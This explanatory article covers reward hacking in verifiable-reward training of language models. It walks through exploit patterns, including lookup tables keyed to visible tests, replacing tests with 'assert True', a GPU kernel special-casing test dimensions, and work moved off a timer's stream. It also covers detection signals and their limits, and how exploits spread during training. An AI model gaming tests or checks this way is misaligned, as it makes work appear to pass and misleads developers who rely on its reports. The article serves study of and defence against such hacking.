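# Finding exploits when code and mathematics are rewarded pass or fail

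## What is a pass/fail verifier, and how can a wrong answer pass it?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains large language models on problems whose answers a computer program can check. The program, called the verifier, returns pass or fail for each answer, and training makes passing answers more likely. Developers use the method mostly for mathematics and code. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach popular two months later with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). One of DeepSeek's models improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a hard mathematics competition during this training, which partly explains the method's popularity. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), RLVR now underpins most open reasoning models.

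Verifiers appealed partly because a program looked hard to fool. DeepSeek's researchers avoided neural reward models (networks that learn to grade answers) for this kind of problem because they had found that models in training learn to game them. Tests and answer keys are probably safer, but a verifier is still software that checks some things and not others, and a wrong answer that passes gets the same reward as a right one. Its score doesn't make it stand out afterwards either, because no answer can score higher than a pass.

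### One step of training

In each step, the model attempts a problem several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. Each attempt is called a rollout. *DeepSeek-R1* used 16 rollouts per question. *Falcon-H1R* (2026), a report on a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, tested groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 and also settled on 16, because 32 took much longer and brought no significant gain. The verifier then gives each rollout a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, though *Tulu 3* used 10 and 0.

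Last comes the update, a small change to the model's weights. A common recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout with the rest of its group. Write m for the group's mean reward and s for the standard deviation of its rewards. A rollout with reward r then gets an "advantage" A:

$$A = \frac{r - m}{s}$$

A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If only 1 of 16 passes, its advantage is about +3.87. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. The pass rate, which is the share of rollouts that pass, should go up over many steps.

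### Tests, answer keys and proof checkers

For code, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, which are small checks that call a function with a given input and compare the result with the expected output. The harness is the code that runs an answer against the tests and reports the result. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a minimal harness. It writes the model's answer to one file and the tests to another, then runs the tests with a time limit of three seconds. It scores the answer only by the exit code of the test process, returning 1.0 for exit code 0, which by convention means that nothing failed, and 0.0 for anything else, including a timeout.

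Real pipelines are larger but work in much the same way. The *Falcon-H1R* harness picks test cases at random, up to a set maximum, and gives a reward of 1.0 only if the program passes all of them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training on SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues from GitHub. The model edits a whole project inside a sealed container and receives a reward of 1 if the project's test suite passes. Some pipelines give partial credit for code. In *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026), the reward is the fraction of tests that pass, which makes the score smoother but doesn't extend what the tests check.

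In mathematics the verifier usually checks only the final answer. It extracts the answer from a marked place, typically a box, and tests whether it equals the reference answer. The test has to recognize equal answers written differently, such as 1/2 and 0.5. The *Falcon-H1R* checker tries string matching and symbolic comparison first, then passes the rejected answers to a second library that handles more complicated expressions. The second stage can therefore turn a fail into a pass, but never a pass into a fail. The *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) describes using a small language model for the comparison, which also outputs 1 or 0. None of these designs checks the working, so a correct final answer passes even if the derivation is wrong. Gupta and Joshi point out that this is an error only if the designer meant to reward valid reasoning rather than just the result.

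A proof checker such as Lean is much stricter. Lean is a programming language in which people state theorems and write proofs, together with software that checks them. A one-line example:

```lean
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The part before `:=` is the statement that adding two natural numbers in either order gives the same result. The part after it is the proof, here a reference to a fact already in the library. Longer proofs consist of tactics, which are commands that break the goal into smaller goals. Lean expands the tactics into a complete formal proof, and a small core program called the kernel checks every detail of it against the statement. The simplest reward depends only on whether the whole proof passes, but Lean also reports errors for each tactic, and *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses that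 finer feedback. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) distinguishes writing a formal statement that captures the intended meaning from proving it. The kernel checks only the proof, so a valid proof of the wrong statement passes.

### Four solutions, one score

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list, so that `[4, 4, 1]` gives 1. The model can see three tests, and the harness returns 1 if all three hold:

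```python
assert second_largest([3, 1, 2]) == 2
assert second_largest([5, 9, 7]) == 7
assert second_largest([10, 20]) == 10
```

Four rollouts come back.

```python
# A
def second_largest(nums):
    return sorted(set(nums))[-2]

# B
def second_largest(nums):
    return sorted(nums)[-2]

# C
def second_largest(nums):
    return {3: 2, 5: 7, 10: 10}[nums[0]]

# D  (this rollout also replaced the three tests with "assert True")
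def second_largest(nums):
    return 0
```

A removes duplicates, sorts the list and returns the second-to-last value, which is correct. B has an ordinary bug. It doesn't remove duplicates, so it returns 4 for `[4, 4, 1]` instead of 1, but it passes because none of the three tests contains a repeated number. C uses the first number in the list to identify the test, then returns that test's expected value. D contains no attempt at the problem, and its new test can't fail.

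All four score 1. If the group also includes four rollouts that crashed and scored 0, the mean reward and standard deviation are both 0.5, so A, B, C and D each get an advantage of +1. The update therefore reinforces D as strongly as A. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) states the general result that training maximises the probability of acceptance, regardless of how that probability splits between right and wrong answers.

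| Solution | Right on `[4, 4, 1]`? | Accepted error? | Exploit? | Way past the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no | none needed |
| B | no, returns 4 | yes | no | coverage gap |
| C | no, crashes | yes | yes | coverage gap |
| D | no, returns 0 | yes | yes | tampering |

An accepted error is a wrong answer that the verifier passes, whether it is an honest mistake or a trick. An exploit is a repeatable way to get a pass without doing the intended task. B, C and D are all accepted errors, but only C and D are exploits. C's method works for any function whose tests the model can see, and D's works wherever the model can write to the test file. B's error is specific to this function.

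But the line between B and an exploit is somewhat blurry. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, stresses that errors like B are persistent, because the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time. Like an exploit, B can therefore be rewarded repeatedly, and a model might learn to sort carelessly as a result.

The other distinction is how the answer passed. B and C use a coverage gap, which lets a wrong answer pass because the verifier doesn't check the part that is wrong. Here the tests cover only the three lists. The harness can also have a coverage gap. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) built a deliberately faulty code verifier that accepts a program if it prints the expected text, whatever its function returns. D is tampering, an exploit that changes the tests, the harness or, in a proof checker, the statement to be proved.

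The two need different fixes. More tests would catch B and C but not D, which wipes out the new tests along with the old ones. The other fix is to restrict access to the tests. In the training pipeline of *Train What You Deploy* (2026), the tests for terminal tasks enter the sandbox only after the model has finished and exited, so the model can't read or rewrite them. This rules out D as written, but B still passes. It also makes C hard, because the model no longer knows which values to return, although Ray notes that repeated reward can steer a model towards a verifier's weak spots even if the model can't see the verifier's code.

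Gupta and Joshi list four sources of verifier errors: the reference answers, the extraction of the model's answer, the checker or test suite, and access that lets the model alter any of these. Only the last involves tampering. If a reference answer is wrong, the verifier rewards that particular wrong answer and rejects the right one, and extra checking against the same reference won't help.

A held-out check is a test, or some other check of correctness, that never feeds into the reward. Here, `assert second_largest([4, 4, 1]) == 1` would expose B. Zhang worked with MBPP, a set of short Python exercises that come with about three tests each. An extended version adds about 105 tests per exercise. While the original three give the reward, the extra ones can serve as a held-out check on the same answers, but only until a developer adds them to the reward.

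### What different authors call a hack

Researchers use "hack" to mean quite different things, so their percentages are hard to compare. Moya and colleagues count every accepted error as a hack, including B.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) starts from much the same rule. A model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The problem and the test are in separate files, and the model can change both. A hack is any run in which the test passes and the arithmetic is wrong, whether the model moved the target to a number it could reach or made the test return True regardless. By this definition, a run that rewrote the test but also solved the puzzle is not a hack, which seems a little odd. For ordinary programming problems, the paper uses a narrower category, "definitive cheating". A language model flags any solution that copies values from the visible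 tests or returns hard-coded results that won't generalise. C clearly fits this category, but B doesn't.

Zhang distinguishes even more sharply between wrong programs that "read as honest attempts" and engineered exploits. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, study something in between. They ask models for a general rule that explains labelled examples, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car", and the verifier checks only whether the answer gives each example its right label. Some models instead list the labels, such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west". This is the same approach as solution C, in logic instead of Python, and Helff and colleagues count it as reward hacking even though the models don't tamper with the verifier.

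The narrow usages are all hard to apply because "deliberate-looking" describes a reader's impression of the code. A lookup table is easy to classify, but a function with one suspicious special case is harder. "Accepted error" requires judging only whether the answer is right, though it groups slips with sabotage. This leaves "reward hacking" for the narrower meaning of earning reward through exploits. Over a whole training run, the sign of reward hacking is that reward rises while real performance stalls or falls.

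### Signals other than the score

A, B, C and D get the same score, so finding the last three requires measuring something else. One possible sign is sudden success, where a model starts passing a problem it had failed on every earlier rollout. Another is an accepted solution that is far shorter, or runs far faster, than the problem seems to allow. Edits to the tests or the harness are a more direct sign, and can be found by comparing the files before and after a run. The fourth is the held-out gap, which is the pass rate under the reward tests minus the pass rate under held-out checks on the same answers. Only the held-out gap has much chance of detecting B.

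## Why does a pass/fail reward hide exploits?

### Sorting by score

Some rewards have no fixed maximum. When a model writes GPU kernels (low-level programs that run calculations on graphics chips), the score is often the speedup over a standard implementation, because developers want code that is fast as well as correct. An exploit can score higher than any legitimate answer, and a developer can find it by sorting the answers by score and reading the top few.

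This would have worked on KernelBench, a collection of 250 kernel-writing problems. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven frontier models on it, and the highest speedup on any problem, 374×, came from an exploit. The task was to compute ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves all others unchanged. The test inputs contained no negative numbers. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input unchanged if it had the exact dimensions used in the test. By comparison, the same model's legitimate kernel for GELU, a similar function, was 8.5× faster than the standard code.

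An exploit can also raise the average noticeably. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), which describes reinforcement learning for faster kernels, 82 of 250 generated programs moved their work to a parallel stream that the timer didn't monitor. The overall speedup came out at 18×, high enough to make a developer suspicious.

Sorting by speedup, though, can flag legitimate kernels and miss wrong ones. The correct output for three KernelBench problems is zero for every input, so GPT-5.5 legitimately returned zeros and got speedups of up to 235×. Zhang and colleagues blamed the problems and removed them. They also found a wrong kernel that was only 1.02× faster than the standard code, so nobody reading from the top of the list would reach it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with answers graded against a list of criteria, advises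 auditors not to read only the latest high-scoring outputs. Those outputs often reveal that hacking exists, but finding out when it began requires comparing them with earlier stages of training.

With a pass/fail reward, sorting doesn't even get this far. Best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score, shows why. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that its results depend on the scores only through their ranks. With a finely graded score and N = 64, about half of the selected answers come from the top 1% of the ranking. If high-scoring errors are concentrated there, selection will keep finding them. (In public collections of answers scored by learned reward models, Gui and colleagues found such failures to be rare, and all of them were in code generation.)

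A pass/fail score gives every accepted answer the same rank, so there is no top 1%. The selection rule that Gui and colleagues study breaks ties at random, so it returns a random accepted answer. If a third of the accepted answers are wrong, then as long as at least one answer passes, the selected answer is wrong a third of the time, whether N is 4 or 4,000.

The same applies to a person reading the outputs. If 60 answers pass and 20 of them are wrong, the ten "best" will contain about three wrong ones on average, as would any ten passing answers drawn at random. That might be enough for the reader to notice a problem. But if only 1% of passing answers are wrong, someone who reads ten has just under a 10% chance of seeing even one wrong answer.

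Partial credit doesn't solve this. If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, an honest solution and a lookup table can both score the maximum of 1. An exploit's score stands out only when it can be higher than the scores of honest solutions.

### Acceptance and the hacked share

Two numbers describe what the verifier lets through. For a given problem, let p be the acceptance probability, which is the chance that a rollout passes. The pass rate estimates it. Let q be the hacked share, which is the chance that an accepted answer is wrong. A rollout is then accepted and right with probability p(1 − q), accepted and wrong with probability pq, and rejected with probability 1 − p. Its expected reward is

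$$1 \cdot p(1-q) + 1 \cdot pq + 0 \cdot (1-p) = p$$

The expected reward depends on p, the probability that an answer is accepted, and not on the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If p is 0.6, the expected reward is 0.6 whether none, a third, or all of the accepted answers are wrong.

Moya and colleagues produced an extreme case with a small language model. The task was to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending, so a model could pass by copying it. After 20 rounds of training with GRPO, the model passed 99.4% of the time on test prompts but was right only 2.2% of the time, which puts q at about 98%. Anyone who saw only the reward would have thought the training had gone almost perfectly. The result isn't evidence of how often this happens in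 practice, because they designed the task to invite it and had first fine-tuned the model on a mixture that included wrong answers the verifier accepts.

Averages over many problems can hide even more. The overall hacked share weights each problem by how often its answers pass, so problems that the model rarely passes count very little. Suppose half the problems in a training set are easy, with p = 0.9 and q = 0, and half are hard, with p = 0.1 and q = 0.9. The overall hacked share is then only 9%, although nine out of ten accepted answers to the hard problems are wrong.

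### Three things the training record can't guarantee

The reward doesn't depend on q, but a training run produces other data that might reveal the errors. Moya and colleagues prove that no method can rely on that data to reveal them. The record they consider contains the prompts, the sampled answers, the verifier's labels, the model's parameters and probabilities, the gradients used to update it, and anything a computer can calculate from these. They included this much so that nobody could blame the result on poor logging.

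The proofs' main assumptions are that the verifier stays fixed during training, that it never rejects a correct answer, and that neither training nor monitoring has any information about correctness beyond the verifier's labels.

Suppose the model produces 100 rollouts and 60 pass. In a "clean" world all 60 are right, and in a "mixed" world 20 of them are wrong. The two worlds have the same 100 answers and differ only in which ones are correct. The verifier gives 60 ones and 40 zeros in both. If GRPO treats the 100 rollouts as one group, each accepted answer gets an advantage of about +0.82 and each rejected one about −1.22, so both worlds get the same update and the same updated model. With the same random draws, that model produces the same next batch of answers, which get the same labels. The same holds at every later step, so the two records stay identical throughout training.

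A monitor that uses only the record can't distinguish the mixed world, where it should raise an alarm, from the clean one, where it should stay silent, because the record is the same in both (Proposition 4.1 in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*). Adding randomness to the monitor doesn't help. If it raises an alarm 90% of the time in the mixed world, it also raises a false alarm 90% of the time in the clean one. A longer record doesn't help either, because the extra entries are also identical. Moya and colleagues illustrate this by scoring a single toy training run under two definitions of correctness, which produces two different correctness curves for the same record. This example demonstrates the proposition but doesn't test it independently.

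Identifying which accepted answers are wrong is harder still (Proposition 4.2). Suppose a developer has learned that some of the 60 are wrong. Swapping every label among the accepted answers in the mixed world makes the 20 wrong ones right and the 40 right ones wrong. This "swapped" world also contains accepted errors, and its record is the same. Any prediction a monitor makes about a particular accepted answer is correct in one of these worlds and wrong in the other. The monitor's error probabilities in the two worlds add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. Even if the developer knew that exactly 20 answers were wrong, there would be about 4 quadrillion ways to choose them.

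Proposition 4.3 also rules out a guarantee that a developer can reduce the errors without knowing which answers they are. The developer would need to lower pq, the probability of an accepted error, without lowering p(1 − q), the probability of a correct answer. Lowering q alone isn't enough. If p rises from 0.4 to 0.8 while q falls from 0.25 to 0.20, accepted errors rise from 10% to 16% of all rollouts. A controller that reads the record and adjusts each training update makes the same adjustments in the mixed and swapped worlds. If they make the 20 wrong answers less likely in the mixed world, they make correct answers less likely in the swapped world, where those same 20 are the correct ones.

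The last result also applies to some common safeguards. Developers often penalize a model for moving too far from a reference model, measured by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the two models assign to answers. If the divergence is K, the probability of an accepted error can differ from the reference model's by at most √(K/2), so a divergence of 0.02 allows a change of up to 10 percentage points. This limits the damage, but the probability can rise or fall, and the penalty can pull an improved model back towards a worse reference. Moya and colleagues get around the last result's limitation by using audits to supply the missing correctness labels.

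### How far the result reaches

The proof is short and may seem obvious, since training never uses the true correctness labels and so they leave no trace in the record. The result applies to any algorithm and any amount of data. Anyone who claims to detect exploits from training logs must therefore be relying on some assumption about what correct answers look like, and it makes sense to ask what that assumption is.

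The result is also a worst-case claim. It rules out a method that works for every possible way of labeling the answers right or wrong, as long as answers the verifier rejects are labeled wrong. For 60 different accepted answers, there are 2^60 such labelings, more than a billion billion, and most are absurd. In the second-largest-value example, one labeling makes A wrong and D, the solution that rewrote its tests, correct. The theorem requires a monitor to allow for this possibility, but anyone who has read the task and knows some Python can dismiss it immediately.

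The theorem treats answers as strings without meaning. A reader who understands the answers adds outside information, even if the record already contains every string. Even partial information can help. Knowing only that `[4, 4, 1]` should give 1 rules out every assignment in which solution B is correct. Moya and colleagues accept this point and say that their results don't imply that every monitor fails on every task.

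The guarantee remains impossible even if the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers. Such rejections allow more assignments, but the clean, mixed and swapped worlds are still among them. The theorem does not cover a verifier that changes during training. Rerunning the same tests would add nothing, but new tests written by someone who understands the task would add information about correctness.

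### What each signal assumes

Most of the substitute signals add no new measurement of correctness. Sudden success comes from the history of passes and fails, solution length from the text, test edits from the model's actions, and running time from a clock. These signals would be identical in the clean and mixed worlds, so they count as evidence only if some belief about honest solutions makes the clean world less plausible. The held-out gap does add a new measurement of correctness, but it also needs an assumption.

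Treating sudden success as a sign of an exploit assumes that skill usually grows gradually, so a first pass on a problem far beyond the model's ability is more likely to be a trick than a breakthrough. *Kevin* (2025), which reports on training models to write GPU kernels, offers some support. In early experiments, a seven-billion-parameter model often copied the reference implementation instead of writing a kernel. *Kevin* attributes this to the difficulty of the task, saying that hacking tends to appear when a task is too hard for the model. Honest attempts at such a problem all fail, so the hacked answers are probably the only ones that earn a reward, and q is close to 1. But models do sometimes learn to solve problems they used to fail, which is the purpose of training. Exploits also aren't confined to hard problems or weak models. A stronger 32-billion-parameter model in the same project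 still cheated by optimising the simple operations in a task and leaving the computationally heavy ones to the existing library.

Flagging short or fast solutions assumes that honest work has a minimum size or cost. For GPU kernels, it is possible to calculate one. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, estimate the shortest possible running time from the hardware's limits:

$$T_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{bytes per second}}\right)$$

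Whenever a kernel beats this time, they inspect both the kernel and the estimate. The estimate depends only on the dimensions of the data, not the values, so it can miss legitimate shortcuts. These shortcuts can be large, as in the KernelBench problems whose answer is always zero. No comparable formula gives the minimum length of an ordinary Python function or a mathematical proof, so whether one looks too short is a matter of judgement.

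Treating edits to the tests or the harness as suspicious assumes that an honest solver has no reason to make them. This is probably the safest of these assumptions when the task is to write a single function. It is less safe when the task is to repair a whole project, which can include updating a test. Looking for edits also detects only tampering, and only when the tampering leaves a trace in a place that someone checks. Lin and colleagues caught programs that replaced the timing functions in memory while running. Comparing the test files before and after would not have revealed this, so their harness checks the memory addresses of those functions.

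*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) goes further in using outside information. The designer of a task plants known exploits in it, and the environment automatically flags any run that uses one. An earlier project did the same with a hidden solution file and counted just reading the file as a hack. These flags are reliable because the designer decided in advance which actions would be hacks, but they don't cover exploits the designer didn't think of.

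The held-out gap is based on the assumption that wrong answers which pass the reward tests will usually fail other checks, and that right answers will pass them. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, makes the same assumption about its visible and held-out tests. But correct solutions can fail a held-out test if they run too slowly. In *EvilGenie*, the honest solutions that failed, either from slowness or a missed edge case, each failed only one held-out test, which suggests that a single failure is weaker evidence of a hack than several.

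The opposite mistake happens when the held-out checks miss the same cases as the reward tests. Zhang and colleagues tested kernels on four versions of the inputs: the original random numbers, and the same numbers multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. The last version exposes the ReLU exploit. But one kernel, written by the model Kimi K2.6, passed all four while doing the wrong calculation. It should have averaged a quantity over a table of about a billion entries using a target value for each column, but it used the value for each row instead. With random data, the two averages are almost the same, and multiplying the data by a constant leaves it random. A held-out table with some pattern in its rows or columns could have exposed the error.

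## Do exploits spread during training?

Exploits sometimes spread during training. In several experiments, an exploit went from rare to almost universal within a few hundred steps. In others, including a determined attempt to produce reward hacking, it barely spread. A pass/fail reward doesn't penalize exploits that pass, but the update also reinforces legitimate solutions that pass, and the two compete.

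### The push given to a lone pass

GRPO compares the rollouts of one problem with each other, so the reinforcement an exploit receives depends on how the other attempts at the same problem turned out. If k of G rollouts pass, the mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. Each accepted rollout therefore gets an advantage of

$$A = \frac{1 - k/G}{\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}$$

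With eight rollouts and one pass, this is √7, or about 2.65. With four passes it is 1. If no rollout passes, every advantage is zero. (The formula would then divide zero by zero, so implementations add a tiny number to the standard deviation.)

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Same, without dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
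| 7 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose one of the eight rollouts contains an exploit. If the model can't solve the problem, the exploit is the only pass and gets an advantage of 2.65. If three other rollouts pass legitimately, all four get an advantage of 1. If all seven others pass, the advantage is 0. Training therefore reinforces an exploit most on problems the model can't solve.

These figures are per rollout. In total, four passes get 4 and a lone pass gets 2.65, so problems the model solves in half its attempts may change it more overall, but most of that change favours honest solutions. A genuine first solution to a hard problem also gets 2.65, so a developer can't just remove the effect.

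Variants of GRPO reduce this effect slightly at best. Gupta and Joshi describe Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation (the last column of the table). A lone pass then gets 1.75 times the push that each pass gets in a group with four, instead of 2.65 times. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups in which all the rewards are the same, but it keeps a group in which an exploit is the only pass.

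### When the hacked share grows

Moya and colleagues work out when accepted errors gain on correct answers. They treat training as a smooth climb, with exact gradients and vanishingly small steps, and divide the possible answers into correct ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its total probability. This is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises that probability fastest. As long as all three groups have some probability, the hacked share q grows if and only if

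$$\underbrace{(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N)}_{\text{correctness-to-hack leakage}} + \underbrace{q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}} > 0$$

Hack bias arises because accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted answers. It is never negative, and if the directions stay the same, it grows with q, so hacking can lead to more hacking.

Leakage can be positive or negative. It is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. This would happen, for example, if early training mainly taught a model to return a complete function in the right format, and this helped lookup tables even more than real solutions. If training mainly teaches the model to sort a list properly, real solutions should gain on lookup tables, and negative leakage can outweigh the bias. When q is close to zero,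 the bias term is usually small, so leakage probably determines whether a rare exploit spreads.

A growing hacked share doesn't necessarily make the model worse. Correctness is p(1 − q), where p is the acceptance probability, and it falls while reward rises only if

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

The dots mean rates of change. When p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, a rise of one percentage point in acceptance adds 0.8 points to correctness. If the hacked share rises by two points at the same time, that subtracts 1 point, so correctness falls by 0.2 points overall while the reward improves.

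The starting mix of answers matters a lot. In simulations where a simple model chose among fixed answers, Moya and colleagues set the initial acceptance rate at two thirds and varied the initial hacked share. When that share was 10%, correctness improved along with reward. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout.

Their language-model experiment, the digit-replacement task with a copyable hint, started from an even worse mixture. In the setting they call N40, where 40% of the last fine-tuning examples were answers the verifier rejects, the hacked share was already 56.2% before reinforcement learning. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same happened in all five repeats and in a second setting with fewer rejected examples, where correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%. Each run sampled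 only 320 answers in total. But accepted errors outnumbered correct answers from the start, so the experiment shows how fast an established exploit can take over, but not how a rare one becomes established.

### Exploits that work on many problems

There is a respectable argument that exploits shouldn't spread at all, and Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, take it as their starting point. If training includes a KL penalty of strength β for moving away from a reference model, the best possible policy gives answer y to problem x with probability

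$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Every accepted answer has a reward r of 1, so the formula multiplies the probabilities of all accepted answers by the same factor. Training therefore filters out rejected answers without changing the mix of accepted ones. For example, a model that gave two correct answers for every accepted error before training still does so afterwards. Zhang's MBPP comparison, in which accepted errors stayed flat, fits this account.

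Even a perfect filter can raise the hacked share over a whole training set. In the earlier example of half easy and half hard problems, the overall hacked share was 9%. If training raises p on the hard problems from 0.1 to 0.9 without changing q, the overall share rises to 45%, although the mixture within each problem stays the same. Li and colleagues therefore calculate the share for each problem before averaging.

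Actual training differs from the filter because it takes gradient steps on weights that all the problems share, often with little or no KL penalty. Li and colleagues studied this with 64 single-digit multiplication problems and a transformer of about 100,000 parameters, small enough that they could calculate the probability of every answer exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right product and one specific wrong number. They varied how many problems had the same wrong number, from one to all 64, while keeping the verifier's error rate fixed.

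Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. After training, this share fell to 2.5% when each wrong number worked on only one problem. When a single wrong number worked on all 64, the share rose to 16.0%, and true accuracy was 84.0% instead of 97.4%. This happens because training on a problem that accepts a wrong number makes that number more likely on the other problems too, while training on a problem that rejects it makes it less likely. A control in which every problem had its own parameters showed almost no such pattern.

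As a rough rule, a wrong answer becomes more common if the share of problems on which it passes is higher than the model's pass rate. The exact rule weights each problem by how often the model gives that answer there and how strongly the problems affect one another. Because pass rates rise during training, an exploit could spread early and become rarer later.

The 16.0% figure is unreliable. The ten runs behind it ended between 2% and 56%, and their median was below the starting level. At three times the learning rate, the same condition ended about 60 points above its starting level, with an increase in all ten runs. But at every learning rate where training converged, wrong answers that worked on more problems did better. Li and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis for why earlier studies disagree.

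If the effect carries over to larger models, tampering is the more worrying kind of exploit, because replacing the tests with `assert True` works on every problem with a writable test file, while an ordinary bug works on few. The accepted text also needn't be identical across problems. Li and colleagues stress that the effect depends on how a model arrives at an answer, and lookup tables with different values for different problems may come from the same habit.

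### Random errors and persistent ones

Much of the reassuring evidence about imperfect verifiers comes from experiments with random errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained the open model Qwen3 8B on MBPP while corrupting the test results. Each time a problem came up in the main experiment, there was a fixed probability that they reversed every result in its group of rollouts. They scored the model with the real tests. With 5% to 20% of groups reversed, the average score over two late checkpoints was within 1 point of clean training. At 30% the loss was about 2 points, and at 40% it was substantial. The uncertainty is wider than these differences, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

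The algebra explains why so much noise does so little harm. Reversing a group's pass/fail rewards changes the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability ε, the average advantage is

$$(1-\varepsilon)A + \varepsilon(-A) = (1 - 2\varepsilon)A$$

At 20% noise, the average update still favors correct answers, with 60% of its usual strength. Individual updates can reward a wrong answer, but no wrong answer gains consistently. For random errors in general, Gupta and Joshi give this factor as 1 minus the rate of wrongly accepted answers minus the rate of wrongly rejected ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the verifier with the same two rates and derives corrections to the training update.

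Even here, tolerance for wrong rewards has limits. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the rewards of individual rollouts instead of whole groups, 10% noise cut the best score from 0.900 to 0.864. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B lost only about 4 points on a mathematics test when rewards were reversed for 40% of questions, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

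Plesner and colleagues say their controlled noise doesn't model persistent blind spots. Most of the errors that matter for exploits are persistent. Another of their experiments suggests how the effects of such errors differ from those of the controlled noise. They replaced the tests with a four-billion-parameter language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The real score peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from this judge kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the real score reached 0.871. They did only one run with each judge and don't claim to have identified an exploit.

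In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and persistent verifier errors. They trained two models to add and subtract decimals, building specific faults into an otherwise correct verifier. Without these faults, training raises accuracy from roughly 20% to 90%. Moderate random noise delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. Persistently rejecting correct answers in a certain format did the same, because the models learned to avoid that format.

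Persistently accepting wrong answers was much worse. When the verifier accepted any answer within a set relative error, it passed nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Almost every rollout then had the same reward, so learning stalled. Another verifier accepted anything that contained a chosen word. With "Certainly", the model began its answers with the word and mostly kept its correct reasoning, but its accuracy levelled off lower than with a correct verifier. With "python", it wrote Python-like code and then made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier.

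Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. They calculate what each rollout's advantage would be under a perfect verifier, then average this over the rollouts that contain the trigger. A positive value means that the triggering behaviour tends to go with correct answers. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers:

| Trigger before training | Goes with correct answers | Goes with wrong answers |
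|---|---|---|
| Common | accuracy levels off too low | accuracy collapses |
| Rare | trigger can spread, accuracy levels off too low | trigger fades, little effect |

The bottom right cell is encouraging because many people would expect a rare and clumsy exploit to fall there. It may be less encouraging for problems a model can't solve, where no correct answer competes with the exploit.

The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how training would go. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers the verifier accepted, so that it accepted only those that were too high or only those that were too low. This verifier made strictly fewer errors at the start, but training against it went worse, possibly because it pushed the model steadily in one direction.

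### Seeding by earlier fine-tuning

Before reinforcement learning, developers usually fine-tune models on worked examples, often from a stronger model. *Countdown-Code* tests whether models can learn exploits during this fine-tuning. Its arithmetic check measures real success and does not affect training.

Khalifa and colleagues first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight off-the-shelf models. Only two learned to hack, and the other six got better at the actual puzzle. They then collected about 16,000 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and kept the 15,599 whose tests passed. Filtering by test results is a common way to clean such data, but it can't remove exploits that pass the tests. About 1.2% of the remaining examples, fewer than 200, were hacks.

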